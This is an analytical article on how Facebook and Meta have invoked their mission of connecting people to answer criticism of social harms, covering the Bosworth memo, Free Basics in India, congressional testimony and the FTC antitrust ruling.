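# Facebook's mission of connecting people as a defence against criticism of its social harms

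## Facebook's stated mission and the criticism it met

Facebook is a social networking service that Mark Zuckerberg and four fellow Harvard students launched in 2004. Users create profiles, connect with people they know, and post text, photographs and video for those people or the public. Its parent company, renamed Meta Platforms in 2021, also owns Instagram, the messaging services WhatsApp and Messenger, and Threads, an app for short public posts. Meta (2026) reported that 3.58 billion people used Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp on an average day in December 2025. Zuckerberg is still chairman and chief executive and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so his account of the company's purpose carries more weight than a chief executive's usually does.

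For most of its history, Facebook has said in its mission statement that it exists to connect people. Its leaders have also appealed to this mission when critics blamed the service for harm, most bluntly in a 2016 internal memo that contained the line "We connect people". A mission-driven defence here means an answer to criticism that relies on the company's declared purpose to justify, excuse or play down a harm. The strength of such a defence depends partly on the exact wording of the mission, which has changed considerably.

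### The wording of the mission

Facebook filed for its initial public offering on 1 February 2012. In a letter to investors included in the filing, Zuckerberg (2012, *Facebook IPO*) wrote that Facebook had begun as a way to accomplish "a social mission - to make the world more open and connected", rather than as a company. He added that the company made money "to build better services", and that a strong business was the best way to get many people to work on the mission.

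In the letter, Zuckerberg also explained why he thought connection does good. Facebook gives people tools to share with those they choose, and he argued that sharing, even among close friends and family, creates a more open culture. That culture would help people understand the lives and views of others, which would lead them to form more and stronger relationships and meet a wider range of opinion. He extended the argument to business, where people would find better products through the opinions of those they trust, and to politics, where governments would answer to their people directly "rather than through intermediaries controlled by a select few". Each step could turn out to be false. For example, people who share more might find more to quarrel about instead of understanding one another better. The figures in the letter mainly measure reach (800 million people, 100 billion connections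 between them), and Zuckerberg did not discuss any harm that connection itself might do.

He did so five years later, in an open letter to Facebook's users published in February 2017, three months after a bitter American presidential election. Ingram (2017) reprinted it in *Here's the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg's Manifesto*. Zuckerberg wrote that giving everyone a voice had mostly been good for public debate, but that the past year had shown it "may fragment our shared sense of reality". He conceded that hoaxes circulated on Facebook. He worried about filter bubbles, in which people see mainly views they already hold, and still more about sensationalism and polarisation. He wrote that social media rewards short messages that resonate, and that at its worst it "pushes us towards extremes".

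Zuckerberg admitted these side effects but still defended the idea of connecting people. In the same letter he maintained that social media showed people more varied opinions than newspapers or television had, and that polarisation also occurs in companies, classrooms and juries. He proposed more connection of a better kind, arguing that people who first meet over a sports team or a television programme find it easier to talk about what divides them, and that Facebook might be unusually well placed to help them do so.

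Facebook changed its mission statement on 22 June 2017, at a meeting of group administrators in Chicago. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg sets new mission for Facebook* (2017) gives both versions. Under the old one, Facebook aimed to make the world "more open and connected" by enabling people to share. Under the new one, it aimed to "bring the world closer together" by enabling them to build communities. Zuckerberg told the audience that he used to think giving people a voice and helping them connect would improve the world "by itself". He said that in many ways it had, but that society was still divided and connecting people was not enough.

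The revision changed Facebook's goal from a state of the network to a state of society. Facebook could make the world more "open and connected" by signing people up, but it could add a billion users without bringing the world "closer together". The practical target that came with the new wording was much easier to measure. Huddleston (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg's New Facebook Mission* that about 100 million people then belonged to what Facebook considered "meaningful" groups, those that matter a great deal in their members' lives, and that Zuckerberg wanted a billion within about five years. Membership of such groups is some evidence of community, but only weak evidence that divided groups have grown closer to each other. KQED made a similar objection at the time in *Facebook Announces New Mission*, arguing that administrators could just as well use the new group tools to spread division.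 Facebook was also responding to a year of bad press with the announcement.

By early 2025 Meta had changed its mission again. In its *Annual Report 2024*, the mission is to build "the future of human connection" and the technology behind it. The 2017 wording still appears in the report, but as a description of one product, the Facebook app, which "helps give people the power to build community and bring the world closer together". Meta says on its public mission page that its services connect people and bring them closer together "when they're at their best", which makes the social claim conditional. A promise to build the future of connection commits the company to a line of business but not to any particular effect on society, and it would be hard to say what would count as failure.

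Meta then began to include artificial intelligence in its description of its purpose. When it reported its results for 2024, the standard company description at the end of the press release still used the mission's own words. One quarter later, Meta (2025) described its work as human connection "powered by artificial intelligence and immersive technologies". On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, which proposed giving everyone an AI system more capable than any human to help them reach their own goals. The letter presents friendship as one goal among several and emphasises personal empowerment, with very little about bringing society together. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which shareholders receive before voting at the annual meeting, still states the connection mission and presents personal superintelligence beside it as a "vision". But when Zuckerberg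 commented on the results for the third quarter of 2026, he chose to mention "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone", according to Meta (2026).

### How the business works

Facebook charges advertisers rather than most of its users. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of Meta's $201.0 billion revenue in 2025, or about 98 per cent. That advertising revenue comes to roughly $55 for each daily user.

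Advertising revenue is the number of advertisements shown multiplied by their average price. In 2025 the number rose by 12 per cent and the price by 9 per cent, which together account for the 22 per cent growth in advertising revenue. Increasing either one requires users' attention. The company can show more advertisements if it has more users, if each user stays longer, or if it places advertisements closer together. It can charge more if the advertisements work better, for instance because it knows more about the people who see them.

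Growth work is the company's effort to add users and links between them, for example by inviting people to import their phone contacts so that Facebook can suggest whom to add. Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. In its annual report, Meta told investors that the size of its user base and their level of engagement "are critical to our success", and that its financial performance depends on "adding, retaining, and engaging" active users. This shows where the company's money comes from, though it is not an admission of wrongdoing, because securities law requires companies to list what could go wrong. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at the company, made the same point when he testified against its record on child safety in August 2026. He said the company is "not going to make any money" from people who step away from the product,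 according to the Associated Press report *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

When a user opens the app, software called a ranking algorithm selects and orders the posts they see. There are far more candidate posts than anyone could read. Some are friends' content, from people the user has chosen to connect with, and others are recommended content, from strangers the algorithm has picked. For each post, the algorithm estimates how likely the user is to take actions such as liking, commenting on or sharing it. It multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has set, adds up the results, and puts posts with high totals near the top.

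The weights given to likes and comments can change which post ranks first. Suppose a user has a 30 per cent chance of liking a cousin's holiday photograph and a 2 per cent chance of commenting on it. For an angry post about politics, the chances are 20 per cent and 10 per cent. If likes and comments count equally, the photograph ranks first, with a score of 32 to the political post's 30. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, the political post ranks first, with 70 to the photograph's 40. In 2018 Facebook made roughly this kind of change to favour posts that prompted exchanges between people.

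Predicted engagement is only part of the calculation. In the letter of February 2017, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had recently begun showing a story to fewer people if they were less likely to share it after reading it, because the headline was probably sensational. The company has business reasons for such corrections. Its annual report lists worries about safety, well-being and the nature of content among the things that could drive users away. Some harms therefore cost an advertising business money. The incentive to show harmful posts is strongest where a post holds attention now and the damage is slow, or falls on somebody who isn't using the service.

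Facebook's mission and business therefore align in some cases but can diverge in others. A new user with fifty friends on the service adds both connections and advertising space, so the company does not have to choose between them. An extra half-hour spent watching strangers' videos also earns money, but it is much less clear that it connects anybody. More money is now at stake, as quarterly revenue has grown from about $8 billion when the company adopted the 2017 wording, by Huddleston's figure, to $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

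### The main criticisms

Misinformation, as the term is used in this criticism, means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them knows it. It includes a bogus cure shared in good faith. Affective polarisation means dislike and distrust of supporters of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement over policy. Two people may hold nearly the same views and still loathe each other's party. When Zuckerberg wrote of polarisation in 2017, he mostly meant extreme opinions. Many researchers measure dislike instead, often by asking people how warmly they feel towards the other side on a scale from 0 to 100. A finding about one does not settle the question for the other.

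Researchers usually report the size of such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people differ on a scale. If people's warmth towards the other party averages 30 points with an SD of 20, and their answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall between 10 and 50. If people who give up Facebook for a month then end up 2 points warmer than those who stay, the effect is 2 divided by 20, or 0.1 SD. An effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to just ahead of 54 per cent of it. That is hardly noticeable for one person, but the same shift across a whole electorate might matter.

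The charges against the company came in roughly this order:

- **2016:** After the US presidential election, critics blamed Facebook for spreading false news, propaganda and conspiracy theories, as KQED recounted.
- **2017:** The complaints widened to hate speech and extremist groups on the service, Huddleston reported.
- **March 2018:** Newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of users without their consent.
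- **2018:** United Nations investigators criticised Facebook's part in spreading hatred in Myanmar, where the army had driven out hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims.
- **April 2020:** An order of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, took effect and required Meta to tighten its handling of privacy.
- **2021:** The Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls, according to Associated Press.
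- **2023:** A group of 29 states sued, alleging that the company had designed features to addict children and hidden the harm.
- **March 2026:** The company lost a child-safety verdict of $375 million in New Mexico, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026).
- **August 2026:** Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17.1 billion over harm to children, News From The States reported in *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026).
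- **October 2026:** A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading users about privacy, a penalty it plans to appeal, as Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, noted.

These complaints are of different kinds. False news and the hatred in Myanmar were harms that users did to one another or to third parties, through connections Facebook had made and with the help of its ranking. The company can at least argue that such harm is an unavoidable result of connecting people. Other charges concern the company's own conduct, such as what it told users about their data or what it withheld about teenagers. In the New Mexico privacy case, the state accused Meta of lying about who could see users' data and about how it handled hate speech and misinformation, according to The Straits Times, *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). It is hard to see how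 connecting people would require lying about these things.

This history leaves open a moral question about Facebook and a factual one about companies in general. The moral question is whether the mission justified how Facebook treated the harms that critics, and sometimes its own staff, brought to its attention. The factual question is whether a company's stated purpose predicts its effect on society. Answering either question doesn't settle the other, because a company with a sincere mission could have a bad record, and one with no mission beyond profit might do little harm.

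## How missions have been used to answer criticism

On 18 June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, the Facebook vice president who ran its advertising business, posted a memo of about 400 words titled "The Ugly" on the company's internal network. He had joined Facebook in January 2006 and had worked on its news feed, groups and anti-abuse systems. The day before he posted the memo, a gunman had killed Antonio Perkins, a Chicago man who was broadcasting live video of himself on Facebook. BuzzFeed News first made the memo public on 29 March 2018, during the Cambridge Analytica affair, in *Growth at Any Cost* (Mac, Warzel and Kantrowitz, 2018). An unhappy former employee had disclosed it.

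### The argument of the memo

Bosworth began with what might follow when Facebook connects people. Someone might find love, or a friend might stop a suicide. Someone else might die because bullies found them, or in a terrorist attack "coordinated on our tools". Facebook went on connecting people in either case, he wrote, and this justified all the company's growth work. He included the "questionable contact importing practices", the "subtle language" that kept people searchable, and the work the company would probably have to do in China one day. Set out in order, with the missing steps supplied, the argument has seven parts:

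1. Connecting people is good in itself. (Stated.)
2. Growth work connects more people. (Stated.)
3. Some of those people will come to harm, and some may die. (Stated, each time with a "maybe".)
4. That harm does not alter the judgement that connecting people is good. (Stated, without a reason.)
5. No less harmful way of connecting people would have worked nearly as well. (Left out.)
6. A good enough end makes any effective means acceptable. (Left out.)
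7. Therefore all growth work is justified. (Stated.)

Bosworth described connection as "*de facto* good", which is ambiguous. He may have meant that connection does more good than harm in practice, a factual claim for which he offered no count of either. Or he may have meant that connection is good whatever comes of it, in which case no count could matter. But he had just written that connection is good "if they make it positive" and bad "if they make it negative", so its value seems to depend on what people do with it. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, argued in *We Connect People* that if the goal is to connect people no matter what, as in the second reading, then it no longer matters what the connections mean.

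He also wrote that connection was perhaps the only area "where the metrics do tell the true story". Elsewhere in the memo he accepted that staff must justify their metrics and check that they are not missing a bigger picture, but he exempted connection from this check. The number of connections therefore became both the goal and the evidence that the goal was good.

Bosworth's defence depends heavily on the claim that no less harmful way existed, but he never made that claim. Suppose a screen that asks for a user's phone contacts produces 100 new links when its wording is vague, and 90 when it explains plainly what Facebook will do with the numbers. Even if connecting people is enormously valuable, only the ten extra links can justify the vague wording. Bosworth instead used the value of all connection to justify each tactic. He came closest to making the missing claim when he wrote that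 Facebook would not be half its size "without pushing the envelope on growth". That supports growth work as a whole, but it doesn't show that each questionable practice was necessary, or that a more open version would have failed.

The harms he named also don't match the practices he defended. He named bullies and terrorists, who are users misusing connections, whereas contact importing is questionable because the people whose numbers are in someone else's phone have not agreed to it. Even if the good of connection outweighed every death, that alone would not entitle the company to bypass people's consent.

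Bosworth also made a business argument for growth. He wrote that the best products do not win, "The ones everyone use win", and that growth had allowed staff who joined to do great work to do it. This argument is in some tension with his remark that Facebook was not connecting people for the sake of its stock price. Any company that depends on the size of its network could also make the same argument, whether or not it had a social mission.

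### What the memo can prove

Bosworth disowned the memo on the day it became public. He said on Twitter that he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it, and that he had wanted to bring hard topics into the open and "consider even bad ideas, if only to eliminate them" (The Next Web, *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo*, 2018). Ortutay (2018) reported in *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo* that Bosworth called it one of the most unpopular things he had written at the company and said the debate it started had improved Facebook's tools.

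Zuckerberg also rejected Bosworth's memo. He said in a statement that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with it, and that "We've never believed the ends justify the means". Twelve days later Senator Lindsey Graham read parts of the memo to him at a Senate hearing. Zuckerberg answered that he had disagreed with it when Bosworth wrote it, and that the comments beneath it would show that the vast majority of staff had too. Graham asked whether he had done a poor job of making his displeasure known. Zuckerberg replied that the company tried to let people express different opinions internally. Graham said he would fire anyone working for him who said what Bosworth had, according to the transcript in CNN's *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018).

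Former employees gave Mac and colleagues conflicting accounts of how the memo was received. One remembered it as among Bosworth's least popular posts. A former senior executive called it "super popular internally", and another former senior employee thought it spoke for most of the staff and that Bosworth had meant it to "rally the troops". The comments on the post would have helped to settle how staff reacted, but according to the Press Herald, Bosworth deleted the post when he learned that reporters had it. The BuzzFeed reporters found no record of what Zuckerberg had said about it in 2016. Facebook put Bosworth in charge of consumer hardware in August 2017, and in 2021 Zuckerberg chose him as the next chief technology officer. These appointments suggest that writing the memo did Bosworth's career little damage, but they don't show that Zuckerberg agreed with it.

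Some outsiders thought Bosworth's exercise was healthy. In the critical commentary *Andrew Bosworth*, Hendrix (2021) recalled that Conor Friedersdorf of The Atlantic had wished that a senior leader at every major corporation would describe its strongest incentives and the worst damage they might do. If Bosworth was playing devil's advocate, he was doing something a careful company ought to encourage.

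The memo therefore can't prove that Facebook made any decision based on this reasoning, but it does prove that by June 2016 at least one senior executive had written that connecting people might get some of them killed, and that colleagues had read it. It is also decent evidence about the growth practices, because a writer who argues for a position he rejects may invent the reasons but has little cause to invent practices such as contact importing. Mac and colleagues took the memo to reveal how well Facebook's leadership understood the risks, but one executive's post is weak evidence about the leadership as a whole.

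### Telling an answer from a deflection

Public versions of the defence are gentler than the memo and take four forms. A company may claim that it does more good than harm. It may admit the harm but ask for less blame because it meant well. It may argue that people with its purpose would not do what critics allege. Or it may say that it has since improved its purpose.

None of these is an evasion in itself. A hospital that answers complaints about a drug's side effects by pointing to the lives it saves has said something relevant. In each reply below, the speaker was deflecting if they invoked the purpose but did not address the specific harm, offer evidence about it, or announce a change that bore on it. This test is easy to pass, since someone can address a harm and still argue badly.

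### "The good outweighs the harm"

Facebook made this argument most fully in India about Free Basics, a service that let phone users open a limited set of websites without paying for data. Facebook ran the service with mobile operators and routed the traffic through its own servers, according to BuzzFeed News' *Brutal Letter To Facebook Shows Indian Regulators Are Fed Up*. The service offered 38 sites, including Facebook, Messenger, BBC News and a site with market information for farmers, according to CIO's *Despite setbacks, Facebook is still committed to India, Zuckerberg says* (2016). Critics said it broke net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all internet traffic alike, and that it would give poor people a small part of the internet, chosen by Facebook. In December 2015 India's telecoms regulator had the only operator offering the service suspend it, and asked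 the public whether operators should be free to charge different prices for different content.

In *Free Basics protects net neutrality*, published in the Times of India on 28 December, Zuckerberg (2015) replied to critics of Free Basics. He compared the service to public libraries, which do not hold every book "but they still provide a world of good". He wrote that roughly one person escapes poverty for every ten who get internet access, that 15 million people had come online through the programme, and that half of those who first went online with Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days. He gave the example of a farmer, Ganesh, who used the service to check the weather and crop prices. He wrote that critics were making false claims that the service was a walled garden, reduced choice and violated net neutrality. He also denied that Facebook's commercial interests were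 involved, saying that this version of Facebook carried no advertisements.

Zuckerberg answered the specific objections rather than deflecting them, and he gave figures. One was that half of newcomers moved from Free Basics to paid data within 30 days, which counts against the charge that it was a walled garden. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure came from the company, left out what happened to the other half, and came with no comparison to similar people who had never had Free Basics. Somebody who can pay for data within 30 days might have bought it anyway. His point about advertisements is also weak, because a company that earns money from its users' attention gains from new users even if it shows them no advertisements at first.

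The larger problem is that Zuckerberg, like Bosworth in his memo, did not weigh the alternatives. He asked what reason there could be for "denying people free access to vital services", as though India had to choose between Free Basics and nothing. He said Facebook was open to other approaches but discussed none. Nikhil Pahwa, a journalist who campaigned for net neutrality, made this objection in the same newspaper. He asked why Facebook had not chosen a scheme that left the whole internet open, and gave the example of Aircel, an Indian operator that offered the full internet free at a low speed for the first three months, according to Global Voices' *Millions of Indians Slam Facebook's ‘Free Basics’ App* (2015).

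The regulator's consultation asked everyone for other ways to give people free access, and most operators replied that there was no other model, or no better one. Facebook meanwhile prompted its users to send the regulator a ready-made message that supported Free Basics but did not answer the consultation's questions. By Facebook's own count, 11.7 million users sent it. In January 2016 the regulator complained that Facebook was turning the process into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". BuzzFeed News reported that Facebook said it had then asked these users to address the four questions, and that more than 1.4 million of them, about 12 per cent, had sent revised comments.

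The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016), issued on 8 February 2016, banned operators from pricing data by content. The rule named no company, but it ended Free Basics in India. In its explanation, the regulator accepted that such schemes could bring people online who had never used the internet. But it argued that because most Indians were not yet connected, whoever picked the free sites would shape what a large part of the population knew. It also said that if people stayed offline because they could not afford data, it was "not clear" how a free sample would enable them to pay for the rest. The regulator still allowed operators to give away a limited amount of data, as long as customers could use it anywhere on the internet.

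Zuckerberg responded the same day. He wrote that the regulator had decided to "restrict programs that provide free access to data", as quoted in exchange4media's *Mark Zuckerberg expresses "disappointment" over TRAI decision*. This description was too broad, given what the rule still allowed. He said that Facebook's programmes had connected more than 19 million people in 38 countries, and that more than a billion Indians lacked the internet. The mission was to make the world more open and connected, he wrote, and "That mission continues, and so does our commitment to India", according to the Benton Institute's *Mark Zuckerberg says Free Basics shutdown won’t keep out of India*. The regulator had objected to one way of connecting India, not to the need for it, and he did not answer that objection. This post was deflection, unlike the article six weeks earlier. Two weeks later he said that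 Facebook would focus on different programmes in India, a change that the ban had forced.

Zuckerberg weighed harm against good more carefully in a speech at Georgetown University on 17 October 2019. Facebook had decided not to send politicians' advertisements to fact-checkers, so a campaign could pay to spread a false claim. He defended this decision by citing the part of the mission about giving people a voice. He argued that voters should see for themselves what politicians say and that a private company should not judge it. He also said he had considered dropping all political advertising but decided against it, partly because a ban would favour incumbents and whoever the press already covered. He kept the policy, and critics could fairly reply that a paid advertisement is more than a voice. But the speech was not deflection, because he addressed the harm they had named and compared his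 policy with an alternative.

Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, made a similar case in a letter to the site's video makers in August 2019. She wrote that an open platform sometimes has to leave up controversial or offensive videos, and that society is better informed for hearing a broad range of views. She said problematic content was a fraction of one per cent of YouTube's content, but conceded that it did outsized damage. The share of videos that are harmful is a poor guide to how much they are watched, because a ranking algorithm can send one bad video to millions of people. She also described efforts to remove videos that broke the rules and to recommend borderline ones less often. Her letter dealt more with a broad class of harm than with any particular case, but it passes as an answer to criticism because she offered some evidence and named relevant measures.

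The argument was still in use at the New Mexico child-safety trial in March 2026. Jurors watched recorded testimony in which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, spoke of social media's power to connect people, including his own relatives on different continents. Lawyers pressed him on why Instagram had kept recommending connections between adults and teenagers despite concern about sexual exploitation. He replied that the company had identified some adults who might be risky and removed them from its suggestions of whom to follow, Fortune (2026) reported. He also admitted that Meta's services can make unwelcome recommendations, such as content about babies for a woman who had miscarried, and pointed to a feature that lets users reset what they see. His reply addressed the harm and relied little on the family anecdote, though removing only the adults Instagram already suspected may not have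 been enough. In his own deposition for the trial, Zuckerberg instead disputed that the examples people cited were clear evidence of harm, according to Fortune (2026).

### "We meant well"

Zuckerberg's written statement to the Senate in April 2018, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (Zuckerberg, 2018), is the standard example of an appeal to good intentions. He described Facebook as "an idealistic and optimistic company" that for most of its existence had concentrated on the good that connecting people can bring. He gave several examples: the #MeToo movement, more than $20 million raised after Hurricane Harvey, and 70 million small businesses on the service. He then said that the company had not done enough to prevent harm, writing "It was my mistake, and I'm sorry".

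Zuckerberg offered good intentions as an excuse. He said Facebook had overlooked the dangers because it was focused on the benefits, but he did not claim that this made the outcome acceptable. Bosworth's memo makes his explanation harder to accept as a full account. Nearly two years before the hearing, Bosworth, one of the company's best-known executives, had listed deaths from bullying and terrorism among the possible results of connecting people. Zuckerberg himself testified that he and many of the staff had read the memo and objected. Some people at Facebook had clearly thought about harm, though optimism might still explain why they did too little about it.

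The rest of the testimony was specific. Zuckerberg explained how a Cambridge University researcher had built a personality quiz that around 300,000 people installed, and how Facebook's rules at the time had let it collect data on tens of millions of their friends. He said that a rule change in 2014 had stopped apps from collecting data this way. He then announced further limits, including one that would end an app's access to a person's data if they had not used it for three months. On Russian interference in the 2016 election, he estimated that about 126 million people might have seen posts from pages linked to the Russian Internet Research Agency. He also said that Facebook would increase its security and content review staff from about 15,000 to more than 20,000 by the end of the year. The answer to all three questions is yes. The testimony would lose very little without its opening about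 idealism, which is a good sign that he was not relying on it.

Mark Zuckerberg appealed to the mission at the end of his written statement on Cambridge Analytica. He wrote that connecting people had always been his top priority and promised never to put advertisers or developers ahead of it. Critics complained that Facebook had given outside developers too much access to user data. A promise about his own priorities was not evidence against that complaint, and it would have been deflection if he had offered nothing else.

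In the questioning that followed, Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a post calling for the death of a Muslim journalist in Myanmar was still on Facebook after 24 hours. Zuckerberg first said that events there were a terrible tragedy and that "we need to do more". When Leahy pressed him, he listed three steps: dozens more reviewers who could read Burmese, work with local groups to identify people spreading hate so that Facebook could close their accounts, and a team to change the product in Myanmar and similar countries. Apart from saying that reviewers need to know the local language, he did not explain the delay. Under the test, this was not deflection either, and he did not invoke the mission.

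An apology can also leave out the mission. In January 2024 Senator Graham told the heads of Meta, TikTok, X and Snapchat "You have blood on your hands", according to Protothema's *Zuckerberg’s apology & other key moments from an explosive Senate hearing*. Later in the hearing Senator Josh Hawley asked Zuckerberg whether he would apologise to the families in the room. Zuckerberg turned to them and said, "I'm sorry for everything you have all been through", adding that Meta was still investing in industry-wide efforts to protect children, Fortune (2024) reported. He gave no evidence and promised nothing new, but he did not use the company's ideals to defend it.

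### "People with our purpose would not do that"

In October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of internal documents, told a Senate subcommittee that the company put profit ahead of safety. Zuckerberg answered the same day in a note to employees that he also posted publicly. He called it illogical to think that Facebook deliberately pushed content that made people angry, and wrote that he knew of no technology company that set out to build products that make people angry or depressed.

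Zuckerberg's claim about what companies set out to do may well be true, but it answers a charge of intent. Haugen's more serious charge was that a ranking algorithm built to raise engagement also spread anger, and that the company was slow to correct it after its own researchers had noticed. A company can cause a harm and fail to correct it without ever having intended it. Zuckerberg also argued that advertisers do not want their advertisements next to angry content. This argument about incentives has some force, though less for harms that are slow to appear. He also disputed the way the press had described the company's research. His appeal to good intentions was therefore a deflection, although the post as a whole was not.

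Bosworth argued from character more bluntly that December, when Ina Fried of the news site Axios interviewed him for a television programme. Fried said that much of what people want to see is negative and makes them angry. He answered that nobody sets out to build a product whose users will later wish they had spent their time elsewhere. Hendrix, who transcribed the interview, replied that people sell cigarettes and alcohol without much regard for whether buyers will regret it. But Bosworth also described a change relevant to Fried's point, saying that the company was training its algorithms to consider how people felt about the time they spent, as well as clicks and minutes.

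Fried also asked Bosworth whether Facebook had done all it could to stop the conversations that led up to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, or whether such things were an inevitable result of bringing the world together. Bosworth said that a service which brings together isolated people from marginalised communities will also bring together people with violent ideologies. "I don't think it's a solvable problem", he said, because the two "come hand in hand". His memo five years earlier was missing this premise. If this premise were true, Facebook could not have the good without the harm, and the memo's argument would be much stronger.

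Hendrix objected that Bosworth had confused reducing harm with eliminating it. Critics ask how much Facebook's design and algorithms add to conflict, and few expect a service of its size to be free of it. Bosworth's other answers support this objection. When Fried asked whether Facebook could make false claims about vaccines spread less easily without blocking them, he said that it was already doing so: "We are on the middle path". If a middle path exists, the company has some choice about how much harm to accept in exchange for connection.

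His replies on vaccines were mixed. He said that Facebook had run what was probably the largest Covid vaccine campaign in the world, which was relevant even though it did not show how far false claims had spread. But when Fried asked whether he was confident that Facebook's tools had done more good than harm overall, he said that individuals choose what to believe and share, and that he was not comfortable denying them a voice. This was his clearest deflection in the interview, because he answered a question about results with a principle.

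### "We have now improved the purpose"

When the memo leaked, Zuckerberg rejected it and pointed to the new mission statement Facebook had adopted in June 2017. "We recognize that connecting people isn't enough by itself", he said in the statement responding to the leak. He said Facebook also had to bring people closer together, and "We changed our whole mission and company focus to reflect this last year".

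The timing makes this a weak reply. Facebook adopted the new wording a year after Bosworth's memo and nine months before the public knew about the memo. Zuckerberg said in 2017 that he made the change because society remained divided, and he did not connect it with growth work. He may sincerely have come to think that the old mission was too simple. But the new mission does not answer the particular questions the memo raised about how the company obtained people's contacts, how it worded its screens and what it was prepared to do in China. Someone who wants to bring the world closer together still needs users and links, and could use Bosworth's argument to defend vague wording on a contact screen.

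Zuckerberg answered one part of the criticism by rejecting the principle the memo relied on, that ends justify means. But he deflected criticism of the practices themselves, offering no facts about them and announcing no change.

Zuckerberg said more about such practices at the Senate twelve days later. Ortutay had reported that Facebook faced questions about collecting call and text histories from Android phones, and that it had explained this only as a way to improve people's experience. When Senator Roger Wicker asked about it, Zuckerberg said that users had to opt in before Messenger collected anything, but he did not know whether the same practice applied to teenagers. In his written testimony, he also disclosed that outsiders had abused a feature for finding people by phone number or email address, using it to match numbers they already held with public profiles, and that Facebook had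 shut it down. The feature had made people easier to find, one of the aims Bosworth had listed under growth. Zuckerberg described the harm and the remedy without invoking the new mission.

Twitter made a comparable change of purpose in the same month that the memo leaked. On 1 March 2018 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that the company loved instant, public, global conversation but had not fully understood the harm it could cause. He listed abuse, harassment, automated accounts and misinformation campaigns, and admitted that Twitter had been too slow to deal with them. He committed the company to improving what he called the health of public conversation. Twitter did not yet know how to measure this, he said, and he invited outside experts to propose ways to do it. Dorsey offered no evidence of improvement, and promising to measure something is easy. But his reply was not deflection,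 because he named the harms and announced a step that others could follow up.

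## Whether Facebook connects people and what good that does

Most of these defences assume that Facebook connects people and that connecting them does good. Bosworth stated both premises in his memo. But "connect" has several meanings, and each premise is most convincing under a different one.

### Links, contact and relationships

A connection can be a link, meaning a record in Facebook's database that two accounts are friends. It can be contact between people who know each other, as when someone messages a sister or reads a former colleague's news. Or it can be a relationship that people value. Growth work such as contact importing produces links directly, and the 100 billion connections in Zuckerberg's letter to investors were also links. But the claim that connection is good is most plausible when it is about relationships. Bosworth's argument works only if "connecting people" means the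 same thing in both premises.

The number of links can rise while the number of valued relationships falls. Suppose a woman joins Facebook in 2010 and adds 150 friends, 60 of whom she would be sorry to lose. Over the next fifteen years she adds 250 colleagues, neighbours and parents from her children's school, and removes nobody. She drifts apart from 40 of the original 60, and 10 of the new contacts become real friends. She now has 400 links, up from 150, but only 30 relationships she values, down from 60. Facebook may not have caused this loss, and may even have slowed it, but we can't tell from the number of links, which would have risen either way.

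In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that longtime users' friend lists had often become an outdated archive of people they once knew. In an April 2022 email thread among Meta executives, one participant wrote that many people's lists were "stale and not filled with the people they want to hear from".

### What people now see on Facebook

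The court made this finding in an antitrust case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in December 2020. The FTC alleged that Meta held a monopoly in "personal social networking", roughly apps for keeping up with friends and family, and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg heard more than six weeks of testimony in spring 2025 and ruled for Meta that November.

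According to company data from January 2025 that the court relied on, Americans spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram viewing friends' content. Recommended content, mainly short videos called Reels, had displaced it. Reels had become the most-used part of Facebook and took up most of the time people spent on Instagram. In two years, the share of Facebook time spent on friends' content had fallen by almost a quarter, while the share spent on Reels had more than doubled.

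Boasberg gave several reasons for the change. Smartphones made it easy to text a group of close friends, which many people preferred to broadcasting news to a thousand acquaintances. Mobile data became fast and cheap enough for video, and better algorithms could search millions of videos for one that would interest a particular person. Friends' posts grew duller as friend lists aged. TikTok, which arrived in the United States in 2018, showed how popular an app built around strangers' videos could be, and Meta copied it. People also became less willing to post in public, so there were fewer friends' posts to show.

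Although Meta's mission is human connection, it won the case partly because connecting friends had become a small part of what its two main apps do. The FTC had to prove that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, and its case depended on treating apps for friends and family as a separate market. If people mostly use Facebook and Instagram to watch strangers' videos, then TikTok and YouTube offer much the same thing. The court also looked at what people did when one of the apps was unavailable. Boasberg wrote that people who cannot use Facebook and Instagram "turn first to TikTok and YouTube" (reproduced in Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). Once he counted those rivals, Meta's share of the market was too small for a monopoly.

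The FTC argued that Meta had made its apps worse by neglecting friends' content, which users said in surveys that they wanted more of. The District Court replied that "their actions tell a different story". Facebook had shown some users 20 per cent more friends' content and others 20 per cent less, and the time either group spent on Facebook barely changed. When Instagram introduced Reels, it withheld them from a control group. Users with Reels spent almost 50 per cent more time on the app and were about 5 per cent less likely to stop using it. Reels also earned Meta less money than other content in the short term, which counts against the idea that the company forced them on unwilling viewers. Judge Boasberg concluded that the shift away from friends' content looked like "a profit-maximizing corporation giving its customers what they want".

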